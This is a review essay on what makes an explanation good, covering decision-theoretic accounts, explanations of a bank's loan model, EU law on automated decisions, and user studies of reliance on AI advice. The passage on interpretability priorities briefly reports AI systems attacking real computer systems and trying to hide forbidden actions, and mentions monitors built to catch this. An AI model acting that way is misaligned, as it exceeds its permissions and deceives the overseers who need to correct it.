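A listener who thinks all four causal structures are equally likely has no reason to prefer either choice, so he picks at random and wins half the time. "Because of the thatch" leads him to pick the roof. If the fire required both causes, this raises his chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8, so the answer has a goodness of 0.3. "Because of the drought" lowers his chance to 0.2, so it has a goodness of −0.3. If either cause alone was enough, the two goodness values swap.

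Alice should therefore name the unusual cause when the fire required both, and the usual one when either was enough. Several experiments have found that people choose causes this way. The manipulation game suggests that they may do so because it points listeners to the things most worth changing. If Bob knows that thatch is rare and hears Alice blame it, he can infer that the fire probably required the drought too. Experiments have found that people also draw such inferences.

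The game is less convincing as a stand-in for whatever the listener might want. It gives points for changing the drought, which no householder can do. It also leaves the audience's interests out of the theory again because, as in Halpern and Pearl's account, an explanation gets the same score for any two people with the same beliefs. That may be reasonable for a textbook, whose author can't know what each reader will do with it. But the score measures how much control an explanation would give to anyone who could change the causes, not how useful it is to a particular person.

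### What the speaker and the listener can do

All the examples assume that the speaker knows the whole truth and wants only to help. Harding and colleagues say future work could drop these assumptions, but their pragmatic listener relies on both. Suppose Charlie is cross about the birthday as well as the lateness, but Alice has never heard about the birthday. She truthfully says "because you were late". Bob takes her silence about the birthday as evidence that it doesn't matter, makes the wrong apology and gets −1. He could have expected 0 from tossing a coin, so her honest answer has a goodness of −1. A salesman could exploit the same inference to mislead him.

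The theory also assumes that the listener reasons better than people do. He may choose badly, but he draws the right conclusions from what he hears and knows. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) applies a similar measure to explanations of AI models' predictions. It proves that an explanation generated from a model's input and prediction is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who already has both, because it adds no information. Such an explanation can still help a person, who may not have noticed what the input implied.

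The same is true of Hempel's melting ice. Many people who know Archimedes' principle are surprised that the water level stays the same, but understand why once someone goes through the steps. The listener in Harding and colleagues' theory would have worked it out already, so the explanation would have a goodness of 0 for him. Guo and colleagues measure what an explanation is worth to real people by comparing how well people decide with it and without it. They note that this difference can be negative.

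Kim's kindergartner is a harder case for the theory, which assumes that listeners interpret every message correctly and treats difficulty as a cost. The speaker considers this cost when choosing what to say, but the formula for goodness doesn't subtract it. The boy also doesn't know what a chromosome is. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard admit that their listener already knows what all the variables are and is uncertain only about their values and how they are related. They add that an explanation is often most useful when it introduces a variable the listener had never heard of.

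### Where the payoffs come from

Someone has to choose the payoffs, and the results can depend heavily on them. Guo and colleagues give the example of a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not doing one is worth some amount in between. If that amount is 0.5, she should do the biopsy only if the chance of disease is above 50 per cent, so an explanation that correctly raises her estimate from 30 to 40 per cent is worth nothing because it doesn't change her decision. If the amount is 0.35, the same explanation leads her to do the biopsy.

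When the payoffs are unclear, Guo and colleagues suggest considering a class of decision problems and looking at the worst case. An explanation that does better than its rival on every problem in the class is the safer choice, but often neither does. The answers about thatch and drought are each better for a different one of Bob's two decisions, so somebody still has to find out which decision he faces.

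Some people who ask why have no decision to make. Someone who wonders why the dinosaurs died out, for example, will not act differently once she knows. If nothing she does affects her payoff, every explanation, even the correct one, has a goodness of 0. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that some why-questions, in science for example, never lead to a concrete decision, and say that extending the theory to them will take more philosophical work. They also stress that a decision problem can be very abstract, like the manipulation game, but it seems forced to say that the person asking about dinosaurs wants to be good at preventing extinctions.

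Scoring a curious person's beliefs seems more natural. Guo and colleagues point out that this can be done with a proper scoring rule, a system of payoffs under which people do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. If Bob were merely curious about the fire, Alice's two short answers would be equally good, since either would raise the probability he gives to the truth from a quarter to a third. The best answer would be that it took both, which would raise the probability to one. The full explanation is worth more to a curious listener than to one worried about his roof. Somebody still has to decide which beliefs to score, because a curious person doesn't want to know everything about the dinosaurs.

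### Explanation or advice

If Alice knows that Bob is thinking about his roof, she could say "replace it". Bob would do so, and the formula would give her advice a goodness of 1, the same as the explanation that cites the thatch. The formula may therefore measure the quality of advice and have little to do with explanation.

A good reply, from *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, is that an explanation gives listeners information from which they can reach their own conclusions, so it can be useful to people with opposite aims. Suppose Alice doesn't know whether Bob wants to protect his house or wants it to burn down so that he can claim the insurance. "Because of the thatch" helps him either way, since he will replace the roof if he is honest and keep it if he isn't, whereas "Replace it" helps him only if he is honest.

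That shows how explanations differ from advice, but the difference doesn't come from the formula. In the theory, an answer counts as an explanation since the word "because" expresses a causal claim. The account of causation comes from elsewhere, and almost any will do if it counts everything that contributed to an event as a cause. Harding and her co-authors also read the four answers in Hanson's example as parts of one causal model. Lewis could accept all of this and treat the formula as a precise way to choose from a causal history that is the same for everyone. A pragmatist could reply that the formula accounts for most of what people care about when they call one explanation better than another, and the causal history alone for very little.

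The formula also allows a false explanation to be good. Suppose thatch alone caused the fire, but Alice wrongly says it took thatch and drought together. Bob replaces his roof, which is the right decision, and her explanation has a goodness of 1, just as the true one would. But if he is deciding whether to leave the area, the same explanation makes him move when he should have stayed. Without it he would have stayed and got +4, so its goodness for that decision is −4.

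## Explanations of AI systems: who asks, and for what (2017 to 2026)

People may ask about the same AI output for different reasons, so anyone who designs an explanation has to decide whose needs it should serve. In 2017, Tim Miller, Piers Howe and Liz Sonenberg complained that researchers were designing explanations to suit themselves, and compared these researchers to inmates running an asylum. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), Martens, Shmueli and colleagues argue that the complaint still applies. They say that researchers often pick a definition of an input's "importance" and then look for ways to calculate it, without asking what anyone needs the result for.

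Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan. The model works out a score and refuses anyone who gets less than 50:

$$\text{score} = 20I + 3J - 4D - 10A$$

Here $I$ is the applicant's monthly income in thousands of euros, $J$ is her years in her current job, and $D$ is her existing debt in thousands of euros. $A$ is 1 if she lives in a postal area where many borrowers have defaulted, and 0 if she doesn't.

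One applicant earns €2,800 a month, started her job two years ago, owes €2,000 and lives in one of those areas. Her score is 56 + 6 − 8 − 10 = 44, so the model rejects her loan application, though a loan officer can overrule it.

### Three faithful explanations

An explanation of an AI system is faithful if it matches how the system really reached its output. The bank could give at least three faithful explanations of the refusal:

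- **The full formula.** The bank hands over the equation, the pass mark and the applicant's own figures.
- **A ranking of the inputs that counted most.** The average applicant earns €3,200 a month, has had the same job for six years and owes €3,000, and one in ten lives in a high-default area. Compared with that average, this applicant lost 12 points for her short time in the job, 9 for her area and 8 for her income, and gained 4 because she owes less. A widely used method called SHAP produces rankings of this sort.
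- **The smallest change that would have reversed the decision.** She would have got the loan if she had owed €1,500 less. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation.

In the ranking, the applicant's debt counts in her favour, yet she would have got the loan if she had owed less. Van Fraassen's contrast classes show why both explanations can be correct. The ranking compares her with the average applicant, who owes more than she does, while the counterfactual compares refusal with approval. Lewis could reply that there is one set of facts behind both, since anyone with the formula and the bank's averages could work out both answers.

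How useful each explanation is depends on who is asking:

| Who asks | What they need to do | Full formula | Ranking | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Get a loan next time, or contest the refusal | Enough for both, if she can work with it | Poor for getting a loan, useful for contesting | Best for getting a loan, poor for contesting |
| Loan officer | Decide whether to overrule the model | Too slow to use | Best, because it suggests what to check | Shows only that one change would have been enough |
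| Developer | Find and fix mistakes in the model | Best for a model this small | Useful over many applications | Useful as a test |
| Regulator | Find out whether the bank treats people lawfully | Necessary but not sufficient | Too little from one case | Too little from one case |

If the applicant wants a loan, the ranking would draw her attention to the wrong factor. It puts her time in the job first, which she can improve only by waiting, while paying off €1,500 may be the one thing she can do this month. Hearing about the €1,500 helps her much more, as long as the bank still uses the same formula when she reapplies. But if she wants to contest the refusal, she needs to know that her address counted against her, and only the ranking or the formula would show her that.

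It is also unclear whether a €1,500 change in debt is the smallest change. Earning €300 more a month, having spent two more years in the job or living in a different area would each have been enough, and the formula doesn't define how to compare the size of a change in debt with that of a change in years of work. Somebody has to choose among these changes, and the best choice depends on what the applicant can change.

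She could work all of this out from the formula with a calculator. But a real lender's model may combine hundreds of decision trees, and its formula would help her about as little as the chromosome paper helped the kindergartner.

The loan officer benefits from the ranking because she may have information that the model lacks. If the applicant left a ten-year job for a better one, two years in the new job are not a sign of instability, and the officer has a reason to overrule the refusal.

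The developer wants to know whether living in a high-default area should lower an applicant's score by ten points. The formula includes this penalty, but only repayment records can show whether it is justified. Martens and colleagues make a related distinction between asking why the system denied me credit and why I am not creditworthy. The applicant's address partly explains the refusal even if it has nothing to do with how reliably she would repay. A developer who confuses the two questions might defend a bad input because it appears in a faithful explanation.

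None of the three is enough for the regulator. The formula shows that the bank uses people's addresses, but not who lives at them. If most people in the high-default areas belong to one ethnic group, the model could put that group at a disadvantage without using ethnicity as an input. To find out whether it does, the regulator needs the results for thousands of applicants.

### When developers already have the formula

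The full formula suits the developer only because this model is so small. The developers of a large language model also have its full formula, which consists of billions of numbers and the rules for combining them, but they can't tell from it why the model behaved as it did.

The interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work. It broke networks down into parts that people could interpret and described how those parts combine to produce behaviour. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had changed its priorities over the previous year. It now concentrates on work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of detail.

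Lindsey gives several reasons for seeking explanations of AI systems. Safety staff need to catch bad behaviour during training and use, and they can't rely on reading a model's written reasoning if newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

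Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving practical problems directly. ("Pragmatic" has its everyday meaning here, not the philosophers'.)

Even experts' tools produced results that needed explaining. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), earlier tools taught researchers a great deal, but their outputs were still complex. The newer method turns a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Lindsey reports that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic already uses, but aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

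In Railton's terms, the team is filling in the parts of the ideal text that safety staff are asking about now. Correctness is still just as important. Someone investigating why a model broke into a company's computers needs the real reason, and a fluent but wrong sentence could do more harm than a page of numbers, because nobody would mistake the numbers for an answer.

### Sorting the people who ask

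Researchers had been classifying the audiences for AI explanations since at least 2018, when Richard Tomsett and colleagues asked to whom a system should be interpretable and distinguished six roles. In the loan example, the developer is a creator, the clerk who types in the application is an operator, and the loan officer who acts on the result is an executor. The applicant is a decision-subject, and the regulator is an examiner. The data-subjects are the past borrowers whose records the developer used to train the model. They may care less about getting an explanation than about what other people's explanations reveal about them.

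Harini Suresh and colleagues argued in 2021 that roles like these leave out too much, because an applicant might also be a statistician. They described people by what they know and the context in which they know it, and treated their goals separately. The example of the physics student in the power cut supports this approach, because her needs changed when her own lights went out.

Markus Langer and colleagues, also in 2021, sorted stakeholders into users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators, and asked what an explanation can do for each. They pointed out that a person may want a system to be fair and may also want to be able to tell whether it is. An explanation can directly meet only the second wish. It might show the applicant that the bank treated her unfairly, but it would not by itself get her the loan.

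Martens and colleagues add five purposes that whoever provides the explanation may have: getting people to accept a system, justifying its decisions, revealing its errors, improving it, and helping people learn over the long term. Getting people to accept a system is usually its owner's goal, and an explanation could achieve it without helping the applicant.

They define a good AI explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, meaning the recipient's own picture of how something works. This definition seems risky, because an explanation can fit by confirming a mistake. In one of their examples, a credit officer believes that only income matters. She receives a SHAP ranking of 20 inputs, doesn't understand it, and ignores a model that would have improved her decisions. "It was the income" would have fitted her picture best, but it would have left her just as wrong about the model.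 The definition needs a separate requirement of faithfulness, which Martens and colleagues clearly want, since unfaithfulness is the first of the seven faults they describe. They illustrate each with credit scoring:

- **Unfaithful:** the explanation cites stable employment, which the model doesn't use.
- **Irrelevant:** it cites every available input, though most made no difference to the applicant.
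- **Unstable:** two runs of an approximate version of SHAP on the same case produce different "important" inputs.
- **Incoherent:** a rejected applicant with no technical training receives a table of SHAP values.
- **Revealing:** the applicant learns the exact income at which the bank approves loans, which the bank wanted to keep secret.
- **Unnecessary:** she receives the top 100 inputs, when $200 more income would have been enough.
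- **Cherry-picked:** the bank mentions her income but not that it would have approved a man.

Most of these faults resemble ones on Lewis's list. Revealing too much is different, because an explanation that serves the listener very well may harm somebody else, in which case nobody should give it. Martens and colleagues imagine a credit card company that explains why it flagged a payment as suspicious, for instance because the amount was a round number. A fraudster would find this explanation faithful, clear and extremely useful.

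### Answering questions nobody has asked

A designer who can't predict who will ask for an explanation, or why, could let people find their own. In *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering*, Sovrano and Vitali (2021) built an interface for this based on Achinstein's theory that explaining means answering a question intending to produce understanding.

Nobody knows how to program an intention, so they replaced it with something a computer can do, answering questions that the user probably has but hasn't asked. They compare this to a university lecture. The students may know too little at the start to ask anything, so the lecturer gives an overview based on a guess about what they would want to know.

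The software turns documents such as web pages and PDFs into a network of linked facts, then groups the facts by the common questions they answer, such as why, how, when and what for. A refused applicant could start with why the model rejected her application and go on to what a credit score is, even if she hadn't thought to ask.

Sovrano and Vitali tested the idea on more than 60 people, using a credit approval system and a program that predicts heart disease. They compared three ways of explaining each system:

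- The "Overwhelming Static Explainer" displayed a large amount of complex information and made no attempt to answer questions.
- The "How-Why Narrator" let people explore the same material, but only through answers to "how" and "why" questions.
- "Explanatory AI for Humans" also answered "what" and other common questions, and let users type in their own.

Researchers found that answering more of people's questions, both asked and unasked, could make the explanations significantly more effective. Satisfaction tended to rise with effectiveness.

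This is encouraging for interfaces that answer questions, but it is weaker evidence for Achinstein's theory. The most capable version differed from the static one in several ways, and a display designed to be overwhelming is fairly easy to outperform. The interface also leaves out the distinctive part of the theory, the explainer's intention to make someone understand. A program can anticipate common questions without that intention, so its success doesn't show that the intention matters.

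They also suggest that legal requirements could supply Achinstein's instructions for an answer. This suggestion is easier to apply, and European law now supplies such instructions for some automated decisions.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice settled much of what that phrase requires.

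A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet Austria told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and that the rest was a trade secret. The information it sent her, including a score, even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

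An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce that decision, so CK went to court again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, CK's value for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert said the company should also provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

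The Court of Justice held that the main purpose of the information is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough to achieve this. The company had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for CK to understand which of her personal data it had used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it had used them. The Court added that the Vienna court might find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

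The ruling combines the two standards that philosophers had been separating. Its words "actually applied" require the explanation to be correct, and the rest of its wording requires the explanation to suit a particular audience with a particular task. Achinstein's definition of a good explanation combines the standards in a similar way.

If the same rule applied to the loan, the bank couldn't satisfy it by handing over a complicated formula. Telling the applicant only that she needed to owe €1,500 less probably wouldn't be enough either, because it wouldn't show her that the bank had used her address. The bank could probably comply by listing all four inputs and saying how much each would have had to change.

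The formula can still be useful to a supervisory authority or a court. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to that authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court therefore rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

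The right that CK relied on concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", so it might not cover a loan that an officer can still approve. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in this respect. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the July 2026 amendments marked, still contains the article. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

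"Main elements" sounds more like the ranking than the smallest change, though a bank could reasonably give both.

It is less clear whether the applicant could use Article 86 in December 2026. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules for the high-risk systems in Annex III, which include credit scoring, will apply only from 2 December 2027. A law firm's alert, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), says the August date covers whatever the amendments did not postpone. Article 86 has probably applied since August, because it is a remedy for the people affected rather than a requirement for high-risk systems. A bank could still argue that nobody can demand an explanation of a high-risk system before the rules on such systems take effect.

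### Choosing the flattering truth

A company that may choose an explanation to suit its audience can use that freedom to serve its own interests. For example, a bank would much rather tell an applicant that its decision depended on her debt than that it depended on her address. Both explanations are faithful, and the one about her debt is helpful to her.

Martens and colleagues give a similar example about a self-driving car. After an accident, the manufacturer blames the state of the road and human error, and doesn't mention that the car braked late. Everything it says may be true, but it chose those causes to avoid blame, unlike the people explaining the road accident in Hanson's example.

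Such explanations are badly tailored to an applicant who already wants to contest the refusal, because they serve the bank's purpose and not hers. But if she only wants a loan, the sentence about her debt is what she needs, and she has no reason to contest anything until she learns that the bank used her address. By choosing what to tell her, the bank has also influenced which task she takes on.

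Giving everyone the same kind of explanation wouldn't prevent this. The bank could send every applicant a ranking and still choose whom to compare them with. If it compared this applicant only with others from high-default areas, the ranking would still be faithful, but it would leave out her address, which would not lower her score relative to theirs.

A better safeguard is to require companies to include certain content, as the Court of Justice did when it said that people must be able to understand which of their data a company used. The bank could still put the €1,500 first, since most applicants probably care more about getting a loan than about suing, as long as it also mentions the address. If a model has hundreds of inputs, a complete list would be unreadable, and someone would again have to select from it. But a regulator could decide in advance that certain inputs, such as addresses,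 must always appear if they affected the outcome.

Somebody outside the company also has to check that what it says is true. CK had reason to be suspicious, because the company told her that her credit was very good just after she had been refused a phone contract because of its assessment. If it had sent her a false explanation that fitted the refusal, she might never have questioned it. An authority with access to the formula and her data could have found the mistake.

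## Does a faithful explanation help people do the task? (2018 to 2026)

Even if an outside authority confirms that an explanation is faithful, it may not help anyone. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to give it to people doing a task and measure how well they do.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used an explanation that could hardly have been more faithful, because it was the whole model. In four online experiments, 3,800 people in the United States estimated the prices of flats with the model's help. Some of them could see its formula, in which $B$ is the number of bathrooms and $S$ is the floor area in square feet:

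$$\text{price in dollars} = 350{,}000\,B + 1{,}000\,S - 260{,}000$$

Others saw only the model's predicted price. Some groups had a version of the model with eight factors instead of two. Everyone saw the same flats and predictions, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each flat, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who could see the two-factor formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-factor version, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

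The formula also made a large mistake harder to catch. The researchers invented a flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model priced it at $1,516,000, about $700,000 more than it would have priced the same flat with one bathroom. Few buyers would pay that much for two extra bathrooms. People who had the model's help gave higher estimates than people without it, and those who could see the formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than those who couldn't.

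The same thing happened when 750 new participants saw prices a tenth as high, but not in a third experiment, in which people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the flat's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, so in the last experiment they warned some participants about it. Among people who got the warning, those who could see the formula did about as well as those who couldn't.

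The formula was very useful to one audience, the researchers themselves. They could see that it gave too much weight to bathrooms, so they knew what sort of flat it would get wrong.

### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

People who had the short formula would probably have done well on Kim's grasp-ability test, in which people say what would have happened if things had been different. They could work out how another bathroom would change the model's price, but their task was to say what the flat was worth.

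Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether results from tasks in which people predict an AI's output carry over to tasks in which people make decisions with an AI's help. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals. In one experiment, 183 people predicted whether an AI would say that a meal's fat content was above a certain percentage. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation. The AI was right three-quarters of the time.

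It explained itself in two ways. One explanation showed four photographs of meals that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. People who received explanations saw both kinds, in separate halves of the experiment:

| | Similar photographs | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: people who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
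| Judging the food: people who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |
| Judging the food: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging the food: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed when the task changed, and those judging the food preferred the kind of explanation that was worse at helping them catch the AI's mistakes. The prediction task alone would have shown the two kinds to be equally effective.

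Buçinca and colleagues think effort explains the difference. To use an AI's explanations to predict what it will do, people have to study them, but someone judging a meal can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. In a further study, 11 people talked through their reasoning as they judged the food, and eight preferred the photographs, as most people had in the prediction task. Talking may have made them pay more attention.

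Explanations helped overall. People who received them judged 74 per cent of the meals correctly, compared with 68 per cent for people who saw only the recommendations and 46 per cent for people who had no AI. The experiment tested which explanations are useful, but it couldn't test whether faithful ones are, because the researchers had invented the AI's behaviour and there was no real process for the explanations to match.

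### Believing the AI when it is wrong

An explanation can also make bad advice more convincing. Martens and colleagues warn that a doctor may follow flawed treatment advice simply because the explanation doesn't conflict with what she already believes.

Earlier experiments tended to miss this problem because the AI was much better than the people it was helping. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) discusses one in which people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with help from an AI that explained its answers. The AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. The explanations seemed to help, but anything that made people follow the AI more often would have helped too, and letting the AI decide alone would have worked best.

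Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and some of these also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or a telling phrase. For the LSAT, it was a short argument for the AI's answer.

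People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations did not significantly improve on showing the AI's confidence. On the beer reviews, for example, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent. Together they reached 89 per cent without explanations and 88 per cent when the AI highlighted the words behind its answer.

Those averages combine two effects that nearly cancelled out. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, possibly because people could easily see most of its mistakes for themselves.

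The LSAT explanations were not faithful and were not meant to be. One of the researchers took them from a test-preparation book or wrote them, with an argument for every answer the AI might give, including the wrong ones. These arguments give reasons to think an answer is right, whereas a faithful explanation describes why the AI gave it. Martens and colleagues' two questions about credit differ in the same way. When the AI is wrong, a faithful explanation can still be true, but an argument for its answer must contain a mistake, which the reader may miss.

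### Explanations written by language models

Language models can quickly write an argument for almost any answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the research on explanations and reliance as conflicting, but recent experiments have often found the same result as Bansal and colleagues. For example, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, both correct and incorrect.

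*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar effect. When the AI's advice was right, explanations in ordinary language increased the share of cases in which people followed it from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, a statistically significant change. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0 per cent of cases without an explanation and 37.7 per cent with one, which was not a significant difference. The effect on following advice didn't differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so the data fit equally well with explanations helping people recognise good advice and with explanations making people a little more willing to agree.

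Making explanations more persuasive doesn't seem to help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only an AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was about the same among people who also saw neutral explanations, but lower among those who saw persuasive ones. The comparison was exploratory, so it is suggestive at best.

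Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by about half a standard deviation. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. So Bansal and colleagues' participants, who beat the AI, were not typical.

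Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from working with an AI, compared with working alone, in experiments where the AI gave explanations. This is weak evidence that explanations help, because those experiments also differed from the others in their tasks, participants and AI systems. They call this part of their analysis exploratory and say that it can't establish causes.

### When people can check the answer

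A clear success comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, who also used LSAT questions. They gave 80 university students ten hard questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose questions so that six of its answers were right and four were wrong. A quarter of the students saw only the answers. The others also saw either the probability that the model gave to each option, an expert's explanation from Bansal and colleagues' study, or an explanation by the model itself:

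| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The students in the last row followed more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so following the AI more often can't explain their result. They were the only group to do better than the AI, which got 60 per cent, but they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

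The same researchers found no such benefit with picture puzzles, in which students worked out which panel was missing from a pattern. Among 100 students, those working alone solved about 25 per cent of the puzzles and those with an AI's answers solved between 54 and 61 per cent. Adding explanations or probabilities made no significant difference. In a smaller study, 27 students answered each puzzle three times. They got 37.0 per cent right alone, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation. The explanations did make them more confident.

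Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations in words suit problems in words. An LSAT question contains a written argument, so a student can check each step of the explanation against it. To check a claim about a picture puzzle, the student first has to translate the words into shapes. This is plausible, but the two experiments also used different AI models, and the explanations may have differed in quality. Each group had only 20 students, all with backgrounds in science or technology, so researchers should repeat the LSAT experiment before designers rely on it.

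Other results fit the idea that explanations help most when people can check them against something else. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave its sources, or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. The photographs in the food experiment may have worked in a similar way. When the AI mistook churros and chocolate for sweet potato fries and barbecue sauce, anyone who compared the meal with the "similar" photographs could see the mistake. The flat-pricing formula was easy to check too, but many people didn't notice there was anything to check until they saw the warning.

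An explanation of this kind can help even if it is unfaithful. A student who wants the right answer doesn't need the argument to match how ChatGPT-5 reached its conclusion, as long as she can compare it with the passage. But faithfulness matters a great deal to a developer who wants to know why the model keeps making the same mistake.

### How to test an explanation

Suppose a bank wants to know whether a ranking of a model's most important inputs helps its loan officers. It could ask them to decide again on past loans that customers have since repaid or defaulted on. It should randomly assign officers to see either the model's recommendation alone or the recommendation with the ranking. If it only compared officers who saw both with officers who saw neither, it couldn't tell which had helped.

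The bank also has to include cases in which the model is wrong, and count them separately. Here are some invented results for 100 loans, 80 of which the model gets right:

| | Recommendation alone | With the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 56 | 60 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected (of 20) | 8 | 7 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 64 | 67 |

With the ranking, the officers make three more right decisions, but this is because they accept more recommendations, not because they have become better at spotting mistakes. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have made 80 right decisions.

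The result changes again when the bank considers the cost of each mistake. Suppose accepting a wrong recommendation costs five times as much as overruling a right one. Without the ranking, the officers overrule 24 right recommendations and accept 12 wrong ones, at a cost of 24 + 5 × 12 = 84. With the ranking, they overrule 20 right ones and accept 13 wrong ones, at a cost of 20 + 5 × 13 = 85. The ranking therefore reduces their mistakes from 36 to 33 but slightly raises the total cost. Accepting every recommendation would cost 100, so by this measure the officers are worth keeping. Harding and colleagues' formula needs payoffs because the result depends on how much each kind of mistake costs.

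Such tests are rare. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI and found that only 128 (0.7 per cent) reported a study with people. Asking people how much they like an explanation, or calculating a score, takes much less time and money than testing whether the explanation helps them do a task.

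Neither ratings nor confidence can replace a measure of performance. The people who judged the food preferred the less useful explanations, and the students with the picture puzzles gained confidence without gaining accuracy. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), interventions that make people think harder about an AI's advice can reduce their reliance on wrong answers, even though people rate these interventions less favourably. Ratings aren't always misleading. In the LSAT experiment, the explanations that worked best also got the highest ratings, but the researchers knew this only because they had also measured accuracy.

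The formula for pricing flats would have received a perfect faithfulness score, yet it made people worse at catching the model's largest mistake. A faithfulness score measures how an explanation relates to a system, so it can stay the same when the audience and the task change.

Many automatic scores measure how closely an explanation resembles one that people have marked as correct, not whether it is faithful. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, compared these scores with the ratings of 75 people who used 15 question-answering systems, five of them artificial. Most of the correlations were below 0.5. As developers competed for the highest score on a public leaderboard, the correlation between that score and people's ratings weakened and in some cases turned negative. The scores were therefore poor guides to what people liked, and the ratings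 don't measure how well people performed.

### What a null result leaves open

An experiment that finds no benefit has tested only one explanation on one audience with one task, and may have been too small to detect a benefit. In Cohen and colleagues' larger puzzle experiment, students who saw probabilities corrected 37.5 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, while students who saw a language model's explanations corrected 16.2 per cent. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but with 20 students in each group, this is weak evidence that the two kinds of help are equally good.

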